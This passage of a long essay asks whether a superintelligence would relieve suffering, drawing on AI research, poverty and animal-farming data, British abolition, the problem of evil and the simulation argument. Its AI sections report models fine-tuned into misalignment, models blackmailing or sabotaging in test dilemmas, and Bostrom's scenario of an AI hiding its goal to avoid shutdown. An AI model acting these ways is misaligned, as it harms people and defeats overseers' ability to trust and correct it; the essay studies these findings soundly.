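Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models tended to be easier to corrupt, although one might expect the opposite if intelligence tended to bring good values. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code, training each open model twice from different random starting points. Only two of the twelve, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Across all the models, size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67. Models that had behaved better at the start also tended to worsen more.

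Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the consistent cases in the other experiment were all above 200 billion. The training data matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. All four became misaligned, at rates between 17 and 35 percent. Small models can therefore become misaligned too, and these experiments give no evidence that greater size protects a model.

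Size is only a rough measure of ability, however, because newer models are usually more capable than older ones of the same size. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed the least. A defender of the moral view could find some encouragement in this, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8's unusual design kept their method of fine-tuning from reaching much of the network. A model with bad values could also be just as hard to change, so resistance to change is not the same as goodness.

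Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at the values models have without such fine-tuning. They wrote 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them many times. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

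Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

The choices of larger models fit a utility function better. Circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 percent in the largest models. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option they valued most over 60 percent of the time, so the preferences had some influence beyond the forced choices. More capable models also had values more similar to one another's, and they tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion.

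The moral view predicts this kind of convergence, and the aversion to coercion counts in its favour. But the values the models converged on do not look like moral truth. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models' values grew alike because the models had learned from much the same text. A better test would be to train highly capable models on very different writing and check whether their values still converged.

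The shape of the models' preferences matters as well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value a model placed on N lives often closely followed a logarithmic curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b are constants for each group of lives. On this curve, going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 is worth as much as going from a billion to two billion. An agent that valued the relief of suffering this way would care far less about each additional animal once it had helped a large number. Nobody should rely on the curve at the scale of galaxies, but it shows that a model can value lives without valuing them equally. These were also models from early 2025 or before, and their stated choices may be a poor guide to how newer systems act.

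### How far moral training carries over

If ability doesn't supply good values, training has to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to improve the behaviour of its Claude models. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced misconduct only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Nearly three times as much training of this kind brought it down to about 1 percent.

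A different dataset achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text. It shows an AI giving careful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

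This is evidence that moral training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, particularly when it includes reasons. It also shows that success on a single test can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had the broader training.

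Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also can't rule out situations in which even their best models would do serious harm. Differences in ability don't explain their results, since they started from the same models each time and changed what they taught them. As with emergent misalignment, a modest amount of text can change a model's behaviour a lot, for better or worse.

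None of these tests measured concern for animals, so a model could do well on all of them and still care very little about a lame cow. Wang and colleagues counted a model as misaligned if it showed malice toward humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and none of the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured involves animals.

### Human writing as a source of values

All this training starts with a model that has learned to predict human writing. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from that writing, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to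 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

Human writing also contains many villains. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on the same content turned into questions and answers written by an AI did. The models seem to have learned what a villain is from human writing, but training on stories about villains was not enough to reliably make them answer as one.

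Training a model on better text doesn't protect it from later corruption either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models trained on different mixtures of text, one of which included extra material about well-behaved AIs. Some behaved much better than others at first. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, all four became misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers.

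Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks learning from human writing may make AI motives less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They compare training to natural selection, which favored humans who passed on their genes but left them with other desires. Carlsmith points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive, whereas a language model already has concepts of honesty and kindness that training could turn into motives. He still finds it plausible that advanced AIs will have strange motives.

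In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that strange motives need not be disastrous, because people don't have to build AIs that pursue long-term goals with extreme determination. An image classifier makes mistakes that no person would, such as taking an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, but is still useful on ordinary photographs. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things could be safe in a similar way. But Carlsmith agrees that if an AI did pursue its own long-term goals with great power, even human-like motives with small flaws could be a problem. His argument for safety therefore doesn't cover a superintelligence that decided for itself what to do about suffering, since it would be that kind of AI.

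Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, is much more pessimistic. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled humans or by searching for whatever actions will bring about the future it wants, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks today's language models are fairly decent because most of the people they imitate are, but that consequentialism is ruthless by default. An AI that wants people to be happy might forcibly drug them, and one that seems to have learned not to lie might have learned only not to get caught.

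Byrnes thinks that only consequentialism can take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. To make discoveries as humanity has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. Selecting ideas by whether they worked would gradually replace the influence of human writing, including the decency the models had absorbed from it.

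A commenter objected that humans also keep ideas that work, but their social instincts stop most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that had absorbed those instincts from human writing might rely on them while it learned. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the process of learning something entirely new. His reply described the models of early 2026 and does not settle whether a system that learned continually could keep the decency it started with.

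Existing experiments test this only indirectly. Wang and colleagues used rewards, rather than examples, to train versions of OpenAI's o3-mini to give bad answers. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it, so a model's starting values can influence how later rewards change it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of teaching Claude its constitution persisted through a period of training with rewards. But those rewards were for harmless behaviour, whereas Byrnes worries about long training that rewards success at difficult projects, where ruthlessness might help.

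Byrnes does not think ruthlessness is inevitable. Evolution gave humans social instincts, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he treats these as a possible starting point for giving an AI good motives. Nobody yet knows what code would produce them. Human-like instincts also would not settle how a superintelligence treated those who suffer. Armstrong observes that human motives include great empathy, but also the pleasure that many people once took in watching torture and executions.

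## What people have done about suffering as their power grew

World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, giving people far more power to act on both the sympathy and the cruelty that Armstrong describes. Humanity is the only agent, in a loose sense, whose power has grown this much so far, so its record is the closest we have to direct evidence for judging the resource view and the moral view. If scarcity explains the suffering that remains, ending it should take more resources than people can easily spare.

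### Extreme poverty

The share of the world's people living on less than $2.15 a day (in 2017 dollars, adjusted for local prices) fell from about 41 percent in 1981 to about 8 percent by 2024. In *End of extreme poverty*, Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026) attribute the progress up to 2010 to rapid growth in poor countries, which brought more jobs, better wages and more productive farms. People escaped poverty mainly because their own incomes grew, and only secondarily because rich countries gave more.

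Giving could now end extreme poverty, at least in theory. If governments knew exactly how poor each household was, topping up every income to the poverty line would cost about 0.08 percent of world output a year. But they don't know, because household surveys reach at most one person in 10,000. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) worked out what governments could do with the information they can realistically get. Using surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76 percent of the world's extreme poor, they trained a model to set each household's payment from facts an official can check, such as what the house is made of.

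Payments of this kind would reduce extreme poverty in those countries from 13 percent to 1 percent for $211 billion a year. That is four times what the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost with perfect information, but about a fifth of the cost of a universal basic income. For the whole world, the estimated cost is $304 billion a year, which is 0.28 percent of output and about an eighth of what people spend on alcoholic drinks.

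Scarcity explains well why poor countries haven't ended extreme poverty themselves, since doing so would take 16 percent of GDP in the average country studied. It explains poorly why rich countries haven't done it, since the total is 0.47 percent of the combined GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts aid from the main donor countries at $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their national income. Much of this never reaches the poorest people, and donors spent $23 billion of it on refugees inside their own countries. The United Nations asks donors for 0.7 percent, which only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded. If the donors as a group reached that target, aid would rise by about $295 billion, almost exactly the cost of ending extreme poverty.

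Incomes in rich countries have roughly doubled since 1975, but the share they give as aid has not risen. If scarcity were holding donors back, they should give more as they grow richer. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that aid from rich countries averaged 0.33 percent of their income between 1975 and 1996. In 2024 it was 0.34 percent, according to the OECD's announcement of the 2025 figures (2026). In 2025 aid fell by 23.1 percent in real terms, the largest annual drop on record, although GDP grew by 1.7 percent. But one year proves little, especially as the United States accounted for three quarters of the fall.

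Lack of will is still too simple an explanation. Nobody has tried cash payments on this scale, and Kharas and colleagues list the remaining uncertainties. For example, transfers worth about 15 percent of the local economy barely raised prices in part of Kenya, but a steady inflow of foreign money could push up a whole country's exchange rate. The choice of poverty line is also somewhat arbitrary. The cost in the 34 countries rises by 64 percent under the World Bank's newer line of $3.00 a day, in 2021 dollars.

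This sort of ignorance could justify delaying a global programme, but it is a weaker excuse for not finding out. Kharas and colleagues propose a five-year trial in one country for about $1 billion a year, which one very rich person could fund. They put the cost of the global programme at 14 percent of what the world's billionaires gained in 2025. They based this on an earlier version of the estimate by Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in which the cost was about 0.3 percent of world output.

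### Farmed animals

Rich countries have mostly failed to relieve other people's poverty, but they did not set out to create it. With farmed animals, people caused the suffering by using their growing power to build factory farms. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, MacAskill notes in *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes his essay with Moorhouse. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports that most of the world's farm animals now live on factory farms.

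People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, or about 11 for every human being. The number grew by 1.85 percent that year, more than twice as fast as the human population. Fish are harder to count because official statistics record their weight. The news site Sentient Media gives a range of 211 to 339 million farmed fish killed a day, or 77 to 124 billion a year. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* projects that by 2033 farmers will kill another 11 billion chickens, 19 billion fish and 230 billion shrimps a year, along with perhaps 4 trillion more insects. It is uncertain how much of this involves suffering for shrimps, and even more uncertain for insects, but there is much less doubt about chickens.

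Treating chickens better would cost little relative to world output. Many of their problems come from being bred to grow too fast for their bodies. *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the benefits of switching to slower-growing breeds. European producers have estimated that a package of reforms built around such breeds would raise the cost of a kilogram of chicken by a little over a third. At a generous estimate of $2 extra for each of the roughly 75 billion chickens that people kill every year, the total would be $150 billion, or 0.14 percent of world output.

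A family living on a few dollars a day would notice that increase, so scarcity does explain part of the demand for the cheapest meat. But if scarcity were the main explanation, the richest countries should have given up factory farming first, and Australia, Canada and the United States are among the countries that slaughter the most land animals per person. MacAskill and Moorhouse remark that people in rich countries would give up very little by not buying chicken, yet most buy it anyway. Values have made some difference. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012, although eggs from caged hens were cheaper. So far, though, economic growth has added animals to factory farms much faster than concern for them has improved their lives.

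### Smallpox and screwworm

People have sometimes used new means to end a kind of suffering altogether, as they did with smallpox, which killed something like 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner showed how to prevent it in 1796, but for a long time the vaccine spoiled quickly in hot countries. By the late 1960s, health workers had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat and a simple forked needle that let them vaccinate about four times as many people with each vial. They also learned to contain an outbreak by vaccinating the people around each case, which took far less vaccine than vaccinating a whole population.

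The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, when an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year still caught the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, around a third of it from international donors.

Cheaper methods explain most of this success. No one had to be persuaded that smallpox was bad, and rich countries benefited too, because they could stop vaccinating their own citizens. Values may explain some of the timing. Europe and North America had eliminated the disease by the early 1950s, but it kept killing people elsewhere for another quarter of a century. The donors' share of the eventual cost was so small that they could have paid it much earlier, though the money would have achieved less without the later techniques.

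The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of mammals and some birds. In the 1950s American scientists found that they could wipe out a local population by releasing vast numbers of males sterilised with radiation. A female normally mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Governments used this method to clear the fly from the United States, Mexico and Central America by 2006, although it has been spreading north again since 2023.

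People eradicated the screwworm to protect cattle. Deer and other wild animals also stopped dying from infested wounds across much of a continent, which may be the largest reduction in wild-animal suffering people have ever achieved. Cheaper methods, rather than concern for wild animals, account for almost all of the change. The eradication stopped at the narrow eastern end of Panama, where a barrier of sterile flies was easiest to maintain. South of it, larvae still eat wild animals alive. Stopping there doesn't prove indifference, since clearing South America would be a much bigger job, but ranchers' losses have been the main consideration throughout.

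A small outbreak in the Florida Keys gives a better idea of what people value in wildlife. In 2016 and 2017, screwworms killed about 135 Key deer, a subspecies with fewer than a thousand members. The authorities released sterile flies and ended the outbreak within months. Saving the deer was a real motive this time, but in large part because they were rare, even though a common deer suffers just as much from the same wound.

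### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best evidence that values can lead a powerful state to make great sacrifices. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free the empire's slaves. Britain then spent decades bribing and coercing other countries into stopping.

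Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.8 percent of its national income every year for sixty years. Britain also lost about 5,000 lives, most of them to disease. Naval patrols, diplomacy and compensation to slave owners made up only about 0.14 percentage points. Most of the rest was opportunity cost, chiefly the trade that British merchants gave up and the higher price that British consumers paid for sugar. The estimate is rough because it depends on how much trade Britain would otherwise have had, and the separate losses they list add up to 1.95 percent rather than 1.8. Even so, Britain gave up several times more, relative to income, than it would take to end extreme poverty today.

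| Use of resources | Yearly share of income |
|---|---|
| World spending on alcoholic drinks | 2.2% of world output |
| Britain's campaign against the slave trade, 1808–67 | about 1.8% of British national income |
| Ending extreme poverty | 0.28% of world output |
| Aid from the main donor countries, 2025 | 0.26% of their national income |
| An extra $2 for every chicken | 0.14% of world output |

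Britain's campaign against the slave trade took a long time to work. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a blog post about research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, the Royal Navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. At its peak, the campaign used more than 14 percent of the fleet. But the patrols reduced the trade only modestly, and the decisive change was a law Brazil passed in 1850, partly under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 percent of the trade, a figure that includes what it achieved by coercing Brazil and Cuba.

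Cheaper alternatives to slave labour explain little of Britain's withdrawal from slavery. Banning the trade required no new technology, and Britain gave it up while sugar production was at a record high. Sugar grown by free workers still cost more than sugar grown by slaves, so Ben West's observation that machines reduced the demand for forced labour doesn't fit this case well. Protecting free-grown sugar cost British consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Gwee and Tan studied Parliament's votes on whether to end the naval patrols against the slave trade and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

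Power mattered more for stopping other countries. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, points out that the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion and left Britain in control of the seas. Parliament also expected the United States to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want to leave the moral credit to the Americans. These considerations help explain why Britain acted in 1807, but they seem unlikely to have sustained sixty years of losses. So changed values, and the domestic politics that put them into effect, probably account for most of the outcome.

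However, the moral view would predict a different change. By the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons already considered slavery immoral because it violated a right to liberty that all men shared, but hardly anyone acted against it until the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the pressure then came from Protestants outside the established Church, who saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish England. These Protestants wanted to save their own country at least as much as they wanted to help Africans.

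The three largest of these denominations included only about 3.5 percent of English adults in 1807 and 6 percent in the mid-1830s. They succeeded partly because the main political parties were closely matched and needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never strong enough to make a society accept such costs. They have only one clear case, but in it several decades of knowing that slavery was wrong had done very little to end it.

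### Whether abundance makes people generous

The Britons who paid for abolition were poor by today's standards. Some people expect much greater wealth to make generosity easier, because selfish wants run out sooner than altruistic ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse express this as

U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on others, and f has diminishing returns. The person keeps spending on themselves until another dollar would be worth more to them if it went to someone else. Suppose this happens at $1 million a year. Someone with $500,000 gives nothing, someone with $2 million gives half, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.9 percent. A person who cares less about others reaches the turning point later, but still gives away almost everything once they are rich enough.

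MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will probably go to whichever wants run out most slowly. But those wants may be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies. Two rivals might each want the bigger galactic work of art, and no amount of wealth could satisfy both. Such wants can also be ideological, such as a wish to fill space with shrines. In the formula, these wants add a third term that grows as steadily as y and competes with it.

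Today's billionaires give some idea of which wants prevail when people become very rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, says that billionaires give barely a larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class, despite being many orders of magnitude richer. Within rich countries, the share that people give may even fall slightly as wealth rises. American charitable giving has stayed at around 2 percent of GDP for half a century, while real income per person has more than doubled.

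The 6 percent figure is uncertain because nobody records billionaires' total giving, so MacAskill and Moorhouse inferred it from surveys of a larger group of rich people. It also leaves out what today's billionaires will give later or leave to charity when they die. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, so gifts may make up 20 to 50 percent of the money they don't save. Their appetite for houses and yachts does seem to run out, as the abundance argument implies, but they then use most of the surplus to acquire more assets.

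Comparing rich people with poorer people is an imperfect test of how wealth affects generosity, because it doesn't hold values fixed. People who care most about money may be more likely to become billionaires, in which case the figures would understate how generous an ordinary person would become with the same fortune. Studying what people do after a large random windfall would be a fairer test. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that abundance will probably increase the share of resources that people use altruistically, but they see no strong reason to think people will use most resources that way. The evidence supports that cautious view, and it doesn't suggest that altruism would be aimed at suffering, since rich donors also give large sums to universities and museums.

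### What the human record cannot settle

The 0.28 percent of world output that could end extreme poverty belongs to billions of people and some two hundred governments, none of which can commit the others' money. In a 2026 survey that Sahoo and colleagues cite, 59.5 percent of respondents in nine rich countries said they would give 0.5 percent of their income if everyone in rich countries did the same and this was enough to end extreme poverty. Some may not have meant it, but others presumably did and still give less because one person's gift would not end poverty. A single superintelligence with the same mild concern would not have this problem, though several competing ones might. The human record could therefore make mild concern look weaker than it is. This explanation applies less to farmed animals, because a shopper can stop buying factory-farmed chicken without waiting for anyone else.

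People's motives also come from evolution, and a machine might have neither their vanity nor their pity. So even if we knew exactly what share of its wealth humanity devotes to relieving suffering, that would not be a good estimate of the share a superintelligence would devote, and there is no obvious way to tell whether it would be too high or too low.

MacAskill and Moorhouse urge caution about treating abolition as evidence that civilisations become kinder as they become more capable, because people judge past changes by the values those changes left them with. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends spread along a beach at sunset, each of whom sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them. Liberal values may have spread largely by luck, and might not have if Germany had won the Second World War. They may also have spread because societies that held them did better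 economically after industrialisation. In that case, the advantage could disappear once machines leave human labour with no economic value.

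## What unprevented suffering says about a powerful agent

People in rich countries could afford to treat chickens better and mostly don't, so factory farms are evidence of what those people care about. The same inference works for any powerful agent. If suffering continues where an agent is in charge, the agent doesn't know about it, can't stop it, doesn't care enough to stop it, or has an overriding reason to let it continue.

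People have reasoned this way about God since ancient times. The early Christian writer Lactantius, in *A Treatise on the Anger of God*, attributes one version to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. A God who wants to remove evils but can't is weak, one who can but doesn't want to is spiteful, and one who neither wants to nor can is both. A God who wants to and can should have removed them, so where do they come from?

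Lactantius argues that God allows evils because wisdom consists in telling good from bad. Infants at a dinner can safely grab whatever they like if every dish is wholesome, and need judgement only if some are poisonous. This argument applies at most to creatures that can become wise, and Lactantius thought God made animals for human use because they lack reason. It doesn't explain why God would let a fawn burn to death in a forest fire where nobody finds it, since neither the fawn nor anyone else becomes wiser.

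### From contradiction to evidence

Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, made the argument more precise. The claims that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good, and that evil exists seem to conflict. Mackie points out that they contradict each other only if one adds two premises: a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can, and there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. Together these premises imply that a good, omnipotent being would eliminate evil completely, so anyone who accepts that evil exists has to give up one of the other claims.

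A superintelligence would not be omnipotent, so suffering under its rule would be evidence about it but would not logically rule out its being good. Mackie objects that if God needs evil as a means to good, then causal laws limit what God can do. Causal laws certainly limit a superintelligence, so it could have the excuse that it needs to allow some suffering as a means to good. For example, it might let a parasite go on killing deer until it had a way to stop the deer from multiplying and starving.

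This excuse becomes less convincing as an agent's power grows. A vet hurts a dog with a needle because she has no painless way to vaccinate it, but an agent that could design new drugs and machines at will would rarely lack a painless option.

Another defence of God is that pain makes sympathy and courage possible, and that these matter more than comfort. Mackie replies that if sympathy matters more than pleasure, then cruelty and callousness are worse than pain, and both are common. He adds that a God who aimed to promote sympathy rather than reduce pain would not be benevolent in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a superintelligence that kept diseases going so that doctors could be heroic would have a goal that competed with its concern for patients.

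Mackie does not list ignorance as an explanation, since believers usually take God to know everything. But a superintelligence could know every detail of an insect's nervous system and still be unsure whether the insect felt pain.

In the earlier model, a powerless agent lacks the resources to relieve the suffering. An agent that has them may still not act, either because it cares too little or because it has an overriding reason. In both cases it values the relief no more than what its project would lose, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. An agent that values the relief at 1 point does nothing if its project would lose 2 points, and one that values it at 1,000 points does nothing if its project would lose 2,000. Someone who sees only the continuing suffering can't distinguish these agents, although the second cares a thousand times as much. If the loss were 10 points for both,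 only the second would act.

### Reasons we might not see

Many philosophers who argue against God's existence begin with a particular case of terrible suffering. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes their usual reasoning that if the suffering doesn't seem logically necessary for any greater good, it probably isn't, which makes it evidence against God. Sceptical theists reject this inference. Dainton's *Natural evil* cites their shared idea that the gap between God and humans is so wide that we shouldn't expect to grasp the purpose of many evils. Similarly, a novice who sees no point in a grandmaster's rook sacrifice has little reason to think it pointless.

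A superintelligence's defenders could make the same reply. Suppose an observer thinks a new superintelligence is as likely to care about wild animals as not. The observer gives it a 90 percent chance of ending their suffering within ten years if it cares, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't, since it might clear the forests for other reasons. If the suffering is still there after ten years, the probability that the superintelligence cares drops from 50 percent to

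(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10 percent

Now suppose the observer decides that an agent this intelligent might well have hidden reasons to leave nature alone even if it cared, and so lowers the chance that a caring superintelligence would end the suffering within ten years from 90 percent to 20. After ten years of continued suffering, the probability that it cares is still about 47 percent, so its inaction is almost no evidence against its concern. But its concern is also nearly useless for predicting what it will do, because a superintelligence that doesn't care has a 10 percent chance of ending the suffering anyway.

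The moral view predicts that a superintelligence would prevent suffering because it understood so much. Its defenders can't keep that prediction if they also excuse every failure to prevent suffering by saying that a superintelligence understands more than we do. The resource view has a similar but less serious problem, since nobody can predict that an agent will find a planet of forests wasteful if humans can't understand its reasons for using planets.

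Knowing an agent's goal limits what its hidden reasons could be. An agent whose only final goal was to reduce suffering might leave an animal in pain for a reason nobody else could see, but that reason would have to be that helping leads to more suffering elsewhere. If the agent accepted more suffering overall, it would have to want something else as well.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's warnings about AI to sceptical theism. Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals. Sceptical theists similarly refuse to infer from apparent evil that God has a bad character. Critics argue that sceptical theism has devastating effects on ordinary beliefs and practices. For instance, someone who thinks any suffering may have a hidden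 purpose has less reason to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Danaher thinks warnings about AI could have similarly drastic effects, which one could take either as a refutation of the warnings or as another reason to heed them.

The parallel is imperfect because the motive Bostrom describes is easy to understand. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi has an obvious reason to hide this from people who could switch it off. People can look for that kind of deception and design tests for it, which they can't do for a purpose they can't imagine.

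### Why a civilisation might not simulate its ancestors

Our descendants might one day be able to create worlds themselves. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001; journal publication 2003), Bostrom considers "ancestor-simulations", which would reproduce a civilisation's past in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that can run them do so in significant numbers, or we are almost certainly living in one.

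The possibility that capable civilisations hardly ever run them is the one that bears on how a superintelligence would treat suffering. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that become capable, i the fraction of those that are interested, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

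piN / (piN + 1)

Suppose a tenth of civilisations become capable of simulating people like us, and those interested in doing so run a million simulations each. If 1 percent of the capable civilisations are interested, 99.9 percent of people like us are simulated. The figure is still 91 percent if one in 10,000 is interested, and 9 percent if one in a million is. Bostrom concludes that most people like us would be simulated unless advanced civilisations converged very strongly on not running these simulations.

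On the *Objections* page of his website, HedWeb, Pearce responds to the claim that the simulation argument undermines his prediction that our descendants will permanently abolish suffering. He doubts that simulated people would feel anything, but even supposing they would, he gives two separate reasons why an advanced civilisation would not run ancestor-simulations.

One argument is about resources. The computers that run a simulation could have run other worlds instead. Anyone who wanted to create worlds full of conscious beings could create paradises, so creating mediocre or terrible worlds like ours would be a waste.

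The other reason is moral. Running an ancestor-simulation would mean recreating Auschwitz, slavery and the burning of witches. Pearce remarks that a sociopath who announced such a plan today would be locked up, not given a research grant. People wouldn't choose to relive even their last toothache, and he expects our descendants to have more empathy than we do.

The resource reason, like the earlier argument about wildlife, works only for those who already prefer the better world, though they need not find the worse one abhorrent. Scarcity would also do little to limit ancestor-simulations. Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take between 10³² and 10³⁵ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² a second, so one history would take at most a ten-millionth of a second. A civilisation that used a billionth of one such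 computer's time for these simulations could run about 300,000 complete human histories a year. The people in paradises might vastly outnumber those in simulated histories, but the histories would still contain an enormous amount of suffering.

Bostrom's estimate covers human brains and assumes the simulator fills in their surroundings only as people observe them. A simulator that saved computation this way might not simulate what wild animals feel. The simulated people would still see injured deer, but the deer might not feel anything.

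### If computing were free

We can separate Pearce's two reasons by supposing that simulations have no opportunity cost, which is an extreme version of the wealth test. In the table, a simulator must choose between rerunning history and using the same computers for something it values at 10 points. Without an opportunity cost, it can do both.

| Simulator | Value it places on rerunning history | If computing is scarce | If computing is free |
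|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly curious, indifferent to suffering | 4 | doesn't run it | runs it |
| Thinks most past lives were worth living | 6 | doesn't run it | runs it |
| Obsessed with history, indifferent to suffering | 15 | runs it | runs it |
| Finds the atrocities intolerable | −5 | doesn't run it | doesn't run it |

If resources were the only reason not to simulate history, anyone with the slightest interest in it would do so once computing took no resources. A moral reason would still apply, because someone who finds the atrocities intolerable would not want to simulate them even then.

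The hardest case for Pearce is a simulator who thinks most past lives were worth living. Pearce himself notes that most people value life despite its tragedies, and that a being who agreed with them might want to replay as many lives as possible. He replies mainly that the computers would be better used to run paradises. He also suspects that our attachment to life as it is partly reflects an inherited bias towards the status quo. If computing were unlimited, the simulator could run both paradises and replays, so only Pearce's suspicion about bias would remain as an objection, and the simulator might not share it.

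Pearce doubts that infinite computing power makes physical sense, but a simulator with finite resources could still give up very little by rerunning history. If a civilisation had already run every kind of paradise it cared about, and more copies added little, its next best use for the computers might be worth less than 4 points. The mildly curious simulator would then rerun history.

The moral reason has a loophole too. Pearce suggests that a civilisation could simulate its ancestors' behaviour as we simulate the weather, without creating anyone who suffers. People who find the atrocities intolerable might not object to that. It would work only if a program can reproduce a person's behaviour in full detail without also producing the person's feelings, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

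*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a philosophy paper accepted by the journal *Analysis*, gives self-preservation as a further reason for a civilisation not to create simulated people, even if it is unmoved by ethics and has no better use for the computing power. A civilisation can't be sure that it isn't simulated itself. If it runs simulations, and the people in them run more, the computers underlying them all may eventually run out of capacity, and whoever operates them may shut everything down.

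This would deter a civilisation even if its computing power seemed unlimited, because that abundance might be part of the simulation it lived in. But it would protect few of those who could suffer. A simulator could reduce the risk by ending each history before its inhabitants learned to build simulations, which could still allow ten thousand years of war and plague. Simulating the age of the dinosaurs would carry hardly any risk, since its inhabitants would never build computers.

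### Enforcing a ban

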